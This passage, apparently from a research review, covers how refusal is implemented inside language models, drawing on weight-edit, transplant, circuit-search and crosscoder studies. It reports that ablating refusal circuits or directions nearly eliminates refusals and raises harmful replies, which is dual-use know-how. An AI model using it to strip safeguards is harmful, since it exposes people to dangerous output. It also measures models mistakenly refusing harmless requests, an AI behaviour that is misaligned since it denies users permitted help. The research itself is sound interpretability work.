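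Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, provide data on both effects. They made six open chat models refuse more requests in five categories, with a separate edit for each: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. For each edit, they chose a set of MLP channels and fine-tuned two copies of the model, changing only the weights attached to those channels. One copy learned to open with a refusal ($\theta^+$) and the other with agreement ($\theta^-$). They then added a multiple of the difference to the original weights $\theta_0$:

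$$\theta' = \theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-)$$

They chose the strength $\alpha$ to increase refusals of harmful requests while limiting refusals of harmless ones. The original models refused 1% to 65% of harmful requests, depending on the model and category, and the edited models refused 14% to 93%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from about 1% to as much as 15.8%.

In the two models that they tested for other abilities, MMLU stayed within 1.5 points of its original value and GSM8K within 2.5. IFEval fell further, but only in Llama:

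| Edit | Llama-3.1-8B: harmless requests refused | Llama-3.1-8B: IFEval | Gemma-3-4B: harmless requests refused | Gemma-3-4B: IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 73.9 | 0.4% | 74.3 |
| Crime | 2.6% | 73.0 | 2.8% | 74.5 |
| Hate | 1.0% | 74.3 | 1.2% | 73.4 |
| Health | 10.8% | 68.9 | 9.6% | 73.6 |
| Legal | 6.2% | 68.9 | 11.2% | 75.2 |
| Sexual | 7.2% | 65.4 | 3.2% | 74.9 |

In Llama, the three edits that lowered IFEval most also made the model refuse harmless requests most often, so some of the lost points may be refusals of IFEval prompts rather than failures to follow instructions. But after the health and legal edits, Gemma refused harmless requests about as often as Llama did, and its IFEval score held steady. The Llama edits may therefore have damaged something that the Gemma edits didn't. Kasliwal and colleagues trained each edit only once, so the differences between categories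 may also be partly noise.

The side effects of an edit depend on which channels it changes as well as on how many refusals it produces. When the researchers edited Llama to refuse requests about crime without limiting the edit to their selected channels, it refused 86.0% of harmful requests and 15.4% of harmless ones. When they limited the edit to those channels, it refused nearly as many harmful requests (83.6%) but only 2.6% of harmless ones. As with the two weight rankings, a broad or poorly targeted change made refusal look harder to separate from ordinary answering than a careful change did.

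### Components shared among kinds of refusal

To choose which channels to edit, Kasliwal and colleagues appended either a typical refusal opening or a typical agreement to a harmful request. They estimated which channels contributed most to the difference in what the model would write next, and selected the top 15% or 20%.

They compared the top-20% sets for the five categories in Llama-3.1-8B. The average Jaccard overlap between two categories was 0.571, with a range of 0.540 to 0.609, whereas chance would give about 0.11 at this density. When two sets are the same size, the share of one that also belongs to the other is

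$$s = \frac{2J}{1+J}$$

An overlap of 0.571 therefore means that two categories have about 73% of their channels in common, compared with 20% by chance.

This is evidence that refusals of different kinds of request use many of the same channels. By itself, it does not show whether those channels also help the model understand requests. Both versions of each prompt contain the same request, so a channel that only helps the model read it would behave much the same in both and get a low score in the comparison. To measure how many channels refusal shares with comprehension, researchers could apply the same method to a task without refusals, such as answering questions about a passage, and compare the channels it identifies with the refusal channels.

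Even among refusals, 0.571 may be an overestimate of the sharing, because the openings for all five categories came from the same two lists. A channel that distinguishes an apology from an agreement would therefore score highly in every category.

The edits carried over from one category to another. After the crime edit, Llama refused 100% of the prompts in a benchmark's legal group, up from 65%, and 97.5% of those in its sexual-content group, up from 67.5%. Kasliwal and colleagues take such results as a sign of shared mechanisms. But the training used generic refusals, which could also explain the results by making the model more likely to refuse any harmful prompt.

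A control experiment shows that the location of an edit can be weak evidence of where refusals normally come from. The researchers repeated the edits using the channels with the *lowest* scores. Llama then refused 45% of harmful requests on average, compared with 65% when the highest-scoring channels were edited, so the scores had some relevance. In Gemma-3-4B, the difference was smaller, with 65% refused for the lowest-scoring channels and 69% for the highest. Fine-tuning can evidently build refusals almost as well from the channels that previously contributed least to them, although the low-scoring health edit also made Gemma refuse 26% of harmless requests.

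Li and colleagues identified their refusal neurons using text alone, but ablating these neurons also reduced refusals when a harmful image accompanied a neutral instruction, by 20 points on average. A separate search for neurons that respond to harmful images found at most nine in any model, and ablating them had no consistent effect on new images. The models therefore seem to refuse some images through the same neurons they use to refuse text, though these results don't show what else those neurons do.

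### Correct and mistaken refusals

A model can keep its exam scores and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. If correct and mistaken refusals depend on the same components, researchers may be unable to strengthen the correct ones without also strengthening the mistaken ones.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Their largest test used one pair based on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They assembled 100 harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model refused, and 100 harmless prompts by an analogous procedure. Copying all the MLP weights made the other model refuse 61 of the harmful prompts, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse only 8. The comparison is uneven because MLP blocks hold several times as many weights as attention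 does. But the result is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a Llama-2 chat model refused almost as reliably with its base model's attention weights as with its own.

Copying the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of the 100 harmless prompts. This is much higher than the rate one would expect on ordinary requests, because Zong and colleagues chose the prompts to bring out differences between the two models. They conclude that correct and mistaken refusals aren't cleanly separable at this level. The two are still partly separable, however. If the safety-trained model refused every prompt in both sets, copying the weights carried over about three-fifths of the correct refusals and one-third of the mistaken ones.

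Smaller transplants were more selective. The MLP weights from layers 8 to 11 alone produced 13 correct refusals and only 1 mistaken one. In a smaller test with 30 prompts of each kind, the researchers added four-layer blocks one at a time, choosing whichever increased correct refusals most:

| Blocks copied | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 5 | 21 | 5 |
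| 6 | 24 | 9 |
| 7 (all) | 19 | 11 |

Mistaken refusals came mostly from the blocks added later. The model may refuse when its total evidence of harm passes a threshold. Harmful prompts would then reach the threshold after a few blocks were added, while harmless prompts that look suspicious would need more. In that case, the same components would produce both correct and mistaken refusals, and the later blocks need not specialise in mistakes.

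That explanation doesn't account for the last step, where adding a block reduced correct refusals. The same thing happened in the larger test, where correct refusals fell from 64 to 61, and in five of the six sequences the researchers built with small prompt sets. The blocks must interact, so a block's effect depends on which others are present. Testing blocks one at a time misses these interactions, as it does for attention heads.

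The block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six of those sequences, across two pairs of models. But Kasliwal and colleagues found that their refusal channels in Llama-3.1-8B were concentrated in layers 1 to 6 and layer 31. The results may differ because the methods measure different things. A transplant shows which changes from safety training can produce refusals. The channel scores compare prompts that already contain a refusal or an agreement, so they would favour early layers that process those words and a late layer that helps choose the next word.

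Wei and colleagues (2024) reported a cleaner separation between safety and general usefulness. According to Zong and colleagues' summary, the study found that about 3% of a model's parameters, or 2.5% of ranks (independent directions within its weight matrices), were critical for safety. Removing these could weaken safety while preserving general usefulness, and the two were easier to separate in MLP layers than in attention layers. This is compatible with the transplant results, since a small part of the MLP weights may be specific to safety, while copying all of them also brings over whatever makes the model too cautious.

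### Losses close to refusal

Removing refusal does seem to affect closely related abilities. Besides the lower TruthfulQA scores, models in Goel and colleagues' experiment mentioned the risk of suicide less often, and a model in Itai and colleagues' experiment made up an actress. MMLU and GSM8K would not show either loss, since neither tests whether a model notices danger or admits ignorance.

We would expect these losses if refusal shares components with judging harm and recognising when the model doesn't know something. The steady scores on chemistry and arithmetic questions are harder to interpret, because removing a refusal signal doesn't remove the knowledge behind the refusal, such as the fact that bleach and ammonia produce a toxic gas. A chemistry score would therefore stay the same even if the model relied on ordinary chemistry features to recognise the danger.

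To test for that kind of sharing, researchers would need to intervene on the components that supply the facts behind a refusal. For example, they could disable the features for the toxic reaction and check whether the model both stops refusing to advertise the two products together and starts getting safety questions about them wrong. The studies of neurons and weights instead selected components by their effect on refusals, which favours components close to the decision to refuse over those that supply the facts.

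## Which refusal components exist before safety training

The weight-restoring experiments showed that undoing a small part of chat training can remove most refusals. They didn't show whether training creates the components that lead to refusals or only strengthens or connects components the base model already has. Comparisons between base and chat models give some support to both possibilities.

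### Base models that refuse

In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and measured how closely the internal states of the matching base models aligned with them. The alignment was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers suggested that safety training repurposes an existing representation. The result is good evidence that base models recognise harm, but it doesn't show that they do anything like refusing. Recognising harm presumably helps them predict the next words of a crime report or a safety warning.

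Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests before any safety training. Kissane and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to chat models built from them. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while the chat models refused 90% and 3%. If the base models had just failed to answer, they would have declined far more of the harmless requests.

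A base model only continues text, but the prompts labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, and an assistant might plausibly decline a request. The refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt format. In the discussion under the post, one participant reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt had only the speaker labels. It refused all of them when the prompt also had an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals were claims not to understand the request.

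In two of the models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusals depended on the same kind of signal before and after chat training. When Kissane and colleagues removed the chat model's refusal direction from the base model, the base model almost stopped refusing. Adding the direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests and could also make them refuse harmless ones.

It is hard to attribute this to pretraining alone, because both models date from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and their pretraining text may include refusals written by chatbots. Readers of the post also pointed out that the developers of Qwen 2 mixed instruction data and text generated by earlier Qwen models into pretraining, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. A base model of this kind might, in effect, have had some safety training.

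Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose pretraining data is older than ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but the results were less clear. Its refusals were short and blunt, while the chat model built from it, Vicuna, gave long, moralistic ones. Removing the refusal direction didn't stop the base model from refusing. Removing the base model's direction from Vicuna didn't stop Vicuna from refusing either, though removing Vicuna's own direction did.

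When Kissane and colleagues added the direction from LLaMA 1's own activity, the model often replied that it didn't understand or couldn't help. These "incompetent refusals", as they call them, resemble the way chat models decline questions they can't answer, so an early form of refusal may have drawn on a general tendency to decline. LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model that sometimes just repeated the instruction, which could account for some of the difference.

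### How far chat training changes the signal

Kissane and colleagues mostly tested whether a chat model's refusal direction works in the base model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) tested the reverse and found that a base model's refusal direction has only a limited effect in the trained model. This also held for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the two models in which the chat model's direction had worked in the base model.

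The angle between two directions is the same in either order, so the asymmetry must come from how the models respond. Training may keep the old signal and add a new part to it. Removing the old part from a chat model would then leave enough of the new part to cause a refusal, while the base model has only the old part. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

Sampling noise can also affect the comparison, since each direction is an average over a modest number of prompts. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) checked this by recomputing refusal directions from resampled prompts. The cosine similarity between the results stayed above 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, but fell to between 0.7 and 0.8 in some early and middle layers of trained versions of Qwen3-8B. A moderate difference between a base direction and a chat direction would therefore be less likely to come from sampling noise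 in the first two models than in those layers of Qwen.

There is also behavioural evidence that training can make use of what the base model knows. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, trained base models on responses alone, leaving out the instructions that the responses answered. The models still learned to reject unsafe requests. They had never seen a harmful request paired with a refusal, so they must have worked out the pairing from what they already represented. (The task is easier than it sounds, because a refusal often names the thing it declines to help with.)

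### Searching a base model for a refusal circuit

None of this identifies the components involved. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched for them in the MLP blocks of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Each block has three weight matrices, and the paper treats each row of each matrix as a separate "neuron", a smaller unit than a neuron in the usual sense.

They attached a switch to every row and trained the switches while leaving the model's weights alone. For a set of switches $M$, the quantity to minimise was

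$$\mathcal{L}(M) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(M) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{comply}}(1-M) + \lambda\,\lVert M \rVert_1$$

The first term is low when the model writes a refusal using only the selected rows. The second is low when the model complies with the same harmful request using only the remaining rows. The third penalises selecting many rows. An on-off switch has no useful gradient, so each switch is controlled by an adjustable number and is on when that number passes a threshold. Training adjusts the number as if the switch were gradual.

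The training set was 100 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a compliant answer. Yu and colleagues stopped after 50 updates and kept the highest-scoring rows, 10,376 of them in Llama. In every model this was under 1% of the total. They then tested the intact model, the selected rows and the remainder on harmful requests from another dataset:

| Model | Intact model refuses | Circuit alone refuses | Remainder refuses |
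|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 35.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.6% | 100% | 0% |

(An appendix gives the number of test requests as 50, which couldn't produce these exact percentages, but the pattern doesn't depend on the decimals.)

The circuit was not working entirely alone, because the researchers switched off only MLP rows and left every attention head running. It is sufficient given all of the model's attention, which might help recognise harm.

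### Does the circuit detect harm?

The 100% refusal rate does not show an ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Every request in the search was harmful, and nothing in the objective penalised refusing a harmless one. The easiest way to satisfy the objective's first term is to refuse every request, which would also produce a 100% refusal rate on harmful ones.

Yu and colleagues don't report testing the isolated circuit on harmless requests, so we can't tell whether it responds to harm. I suspect it mostly doesn't, because the intact models refused at most half of the harmful requests, while the circuit refused all of them. Something in the other 99% of the rows must normally suppress refusals, and that could include the components that judge whether a request should be refused. The circuit would then be closer to the part of the model that produces a refusal than to the whole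 process of recognizing harm and refusing.

The ablation results are stronger evidence because the rest of the model was still running. Yu and colleagues switched off either the circuit or an equal number of random rows, then tested the models on 159 harmful requests. The Mistral model in this experiment was instruction-tuned, so only Llama and Qwen were base models.

| Model | Measure | Intact | Circuit ablated | Random rows ablated |
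|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Refusals | 55% | 0% | 38% |
| Llama-3-8B | Harmful replies | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Refusals | 61% | 0.6% | 23% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmful replies | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Refusals | 36% | 0.6% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harmful replies | 42% | 88% | 35% |

In Llama and Mistral, the circuit clearly matters more than random rows do. The evidence is weaker for Qwen, where switching off random rows removed over half of the refusals and nearly doubled the harmful replies, so some of the circuit's effect there is probably general disruption. The comparison also used only one random set of rows per model.

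The remaining rows can evidently still produce harmful answers, but the search selected for that. Yu and colleagues don't report how the ablation affected mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary prose, so the ablated rows could be specific to refusing or useful in many kinds of reply that don't resemble the compliant answers used in the search.

All three models are also recent enough that their pretraining data could have included chatbot refusals. The circuits therefore show that refusal components can exist before a developer's own safety training, but not that ordinary text produces them.

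### Many circuits, or one with interchangeable parts

When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, they got a different circuit each time. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.26, which means that two circuits of equal size share about 41% of their rows. This is nearly 70 times the overlap of about 0.004 expected between two random circuits at a density of about 0.75%.

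Yu and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly and suggest that the shared rows may be related to basic language ability. If so, the most reproducible part of the refusal circuit is also the least specific to refusal. They could test this by running the same search for another stock reply, such as an offer to help, and checking whether the same rows appear.

The redundancy is probably limited, however. If the model had several independent circuits, it should keep refusing when one is switched off, but refusals nearly vanished. The simplest explanation is that the shared rows are necessary and the search can return different sets of other rows. It's also possible that the circuits overlap more in function than in the rows they contain, so that damage to one disrupts the others.

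Yu and colleagues next tracked the circuit through the early stages of safety training in Llama-3-8B. They saved 20 checkpoints and started each search from the circuit found at the previous one. The overlap between successive circuits fell from 0.98 at the start to 0.78. The base model's circuit had an overlap of about 0.60 with later ones, which means that about three-quarters of its rows remained.

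The search method could produce this appearance of gradual rebuilding. Starting each search from the previous answer guarantees a fair amount of continuity, and searches are noisy, as the 0.26 shows. No control repeated the search on an *unchanged* model from the same starting circuit. If the overlap also fell to 0.78 there, the apparent drift would come from the search rather than from safety training.

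### Training only the circuit

If safety training normally strengthens an existing circuit, it might be enough to train that circuit and leave everything else fixed. Yu and colleagues tried this, using a standard method that learns a small adjustment to the weights. They compared adjusting the circuit's rows with adjusting an equal number of random rows, and with adjusting all the MLP and attention matrices. The results after training on examples of refusals were:

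| Model | Weights adjusted | Harmful replies | Harmless requests refused | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 50.3% | 0.8% | 50.3 |
| | All | 17.0% | 18.8% | 45.8 |
| | Random rows | 18.9% | 2.8% | 49.1 |
| | Circuit | 5.7% | 1.6% | 48.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 34.0% | 5.2% | 83.1 |
| | All | 0.6% | 28.4% | 80.5 |
| | Random rows | 20.8% | 5.6% | 84.1 |
| | Circuit | 6.9% | 6.8% | 83.2 |
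| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 39.6% | 0.8% | 33.4 |
| | All | 0.6% | 7.6% | 30.6 |
| | Random rows | 9.4% | 5.2% | 31.0 |
| | Circuit | 2.5% | 5.6% | 32.7 |

Training the circuit made harmful replies rare, and refusals of harmless requests stayed fairly low. Mathematics scores barely changed, and MMLU scores changed by half a point or less.

Circuit training reduced harmful replies more than training random rows did, and the difference held across four training runs. In Llama, the harmful reply rate averaged 5.5% for the circuit and 20.3% for random rows. But training random rows kept refusals of harmless requests about as low and preserved mathematical ability about as well, so those two benefits seem to come mostly from changing few weights rather than from which ones are changed.

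Yu and colleagues propose that safety training normally harms other abilities because changes to refusal circuits spill over into parameters those abilities need. The results are compatible with this, but they don't show that the circuit is safer to change than other parts of the model, because changing a random selection does about as little damage.

The low rate of mistaken refusals also had a drawback, because a model that refuses fewer borderline requests will answer more of the harmful ones. On harmful requests worded to look harmless, Llama gave harmful replies 62.0% of the time after circuit training, down only slightly from 64.5% before it. Adjusting all the weights reduced this to 50.5%. For Qwen, the figures were 47.5% after circuit training and 30.5% after adjusting all the weights.

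Results also varied with the type of training. When the researchers trained Qwen on pairs of better and worse replies, all three methods eliminated harmful replies on the main test, and random rows led to fewer mistaken refusals (8.0%) than the circuit did (17.6%).

As in Kasliwal and colleagues' experiments, a good place to edit isn't necessarily where refusals normally arise. Yu and colleagues' circuit is a better starting point than random rows, at least for Llama, but ordinary safety training may well change other weights.

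### Why training reuses what is already there

It is easier to examine how refusal training comes to use particular components in a model with only two layers. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained such models on two simple tasks. Each input shows four short strings of symbols with answers, then a fifth string without one. In the copy-first task the answer is the string's first symbol, and in the copy-last task it is the last. The input doesn't name the task, so the model has to infer it from the examples.

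The researchers varied only the order of training. In the balanced curriculum, the two tasks appeared equally often throughout. In the imbalanced curriculum, copy-last made up 90% of the examples at the start, and its share fell steadily to half. All 100 models trained on the imbalanced curriculum learned to solve new examples of both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced one. Later comparisons use only the models that succeeded.

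The curricula produced models with different internal structures. When the researchers replaced the second attention layer's output with its average, the balanced models got much worse at both tasks, scoring 51.9% on copy-first and 42.9% on copy-last. The imbalanced models fell to 2.1% on copy-first but still scored 99.1% on copy-last. Learning one task early had apparently led the imbalanced models to use separate mechanisms for the two tasks.

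The researchers used activation patching to identify the routes. They took an input, switched the answers in its examples to the other task's rule, and restored one component's original activity to see whether the original answer came back. In balanced models, restoring the keys of the second attention layer, which help determine where it attends, was enough to bring back the original answer in both tasks. In imbalanced models, the keys mattered most for copy-first and the second MLP block for copy-last, with some overlap.

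Bruijns and colleagues then trained the models to refuse one task by producing a special refusal symbol, while continuing to do the other. They patched activity from a refused input into a matching input for the permitted task to find out which components could cause a refusal. In balanced models, the keys could again do this, and the MLP block did not contribute. In imbalanced models, both the attention layer and the MLP block could cause a refusal. In both cases, refusal used the components that the original tasks depended on.

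This makes sense because a model that refuses only one task has to distinguish that task from others, and pretraining has already built components that carry this information. Adjusting them is likely to reduce the training error faster than building a second detector. The patching results don't suggest that training instead changed only the final step that turns the model's state into an output.

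Shared attention heads also explain why the balanced models often refused the permitted task, especially early in refusal training, while the imbalanced models rarely did. When both tasks run through the same heads, a change that promotes refusal on one also promotes it on the other until the model learns to separate them. Across many variations of the set-up, models with more separate routes tended to refuse the permitted task less, even in the rare cases where balanced training had produced those routes. This suggests that the internal arrangement matters more than the curriculum that led to it.

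Chat models may refuse harmless requests for a similar reason, and the "bomb" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku looks like an example. A model probably learns to process murder plots and safety leaflets about poison with many of the same components, so linking refusal to those components would also affect harmless questions.

The analogy is limited because the toy tasks are two fixed rules, neither of which involves harm, and a two-layer model has very few places where a component could form. Bruijns and colleagues say it isn't clear how far the effect extends to large models that learn many tasks at once. The experiment does show that refusal training can work by repurposing existing components, and that mistaken refusals can follow from how pretraining arranged them.

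### Features found only in chat models

The best evidence that chat training adds something new comes from a comparison of Gemma 2 2B with its base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder, which is a single dictionary for two models. Each feature $j$ has one activity $f_j$ for a given text but writes a different vector in each model:

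$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If the base vector has almost no length, the feature contributes only to the chat model and counts as chat-only.

Earlier work had identified chat-only features this way, but Minder and colleagues found that most of those their standard crosscoder produced were artefacts. Training penalises the length of every vector, so if a feature is weak in the base model, its vector for that model can shrink to zero. The crosscoder can also represent one concept twice, using a chat-only feature for the chat model and a combination of other features for the base model.

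To catch both errors, they took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how much of it they would need to add to best explain the base model's activity. They divided this amount by the corresponding amount for the chat model:

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They calculated the ratio separately for what the dictionary reproduced and for what it missed, because the two errors show up in different places. They also trained a second crosscoder that keeps only the most active features instead of penalising length, and most of its chat-only features passed the test.

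Five of the features they describe concern refusal and respond to requests for harmful instructions, harmful content in the user's message, sensitive subjects in general, offensive stereotypes, and the model having just refused. The triggers can be quite specific. For example, the stereotype feature is active on a remark about disliking French people but not on a question about building a bomb.

Two of these features also cause Gemma to start refusing. When Minder and colleagues asked it how to make cheese while strengthening the harmful-instructions feature, Gemma declined, citing complexity and safety. When they instead strengthened the stereotype feature to five times its highest observed activity, Gemma warned about harmful stereotypes. In both cases it then answered the question, so neither feature could sustain a refusal by itself.

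All five features were present to some degree in the base model. For the part of the activity that the dictionary reproduced, the ratio was 0.15 to 0.25 for the four features that respond to the user's message and 0.06 for the one that is active after a refusal. Recognition may therefore come more from pretraining than the response does, but five features are far too few to settle this.

Chat training added features for refusing harmful requests, but it also added features that respond to false statements by the user, missing information, and questions about events too recent to be in the training data. Other features are for summaries, jokes and the length of reply a user wants. Refusal features seem to be part of a broader set that helps determine how the model replies as an assistant.

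The main difficulty, which Minder and colleagues raise themselves, is that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to activate on different text. Each feature has a single activation for both models. If the base model represents dangerous instructions when processing a thriller, and the chat model also does so when a user asks for them, the dictionary may need a separate chat-only feature for the user's request. The chat template makes this more likely, because between 27% and 97% of the refusal features' activity falls on template tokens, which the base model's training did little to distinguish from other text.

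The same problem affects the observation that Anthropic's pretraining-only dictionaries contain few refusal features and the finding that harm pressure doesn't affect Claude's base model. Both show that something changes after pretraining, but a new trigger for an old component could explain either.

Chat-only features are also compatible with Kissane and colleagues' finding that a chat model's refusal direction works in its base model. The base model could supply part of the direction through ordinary representations of harm, and chat training could add features that write along that direction when a user makes a request. Kissane and colleagues tested a larger Gemma model, so nobody has shown both results in the same model.
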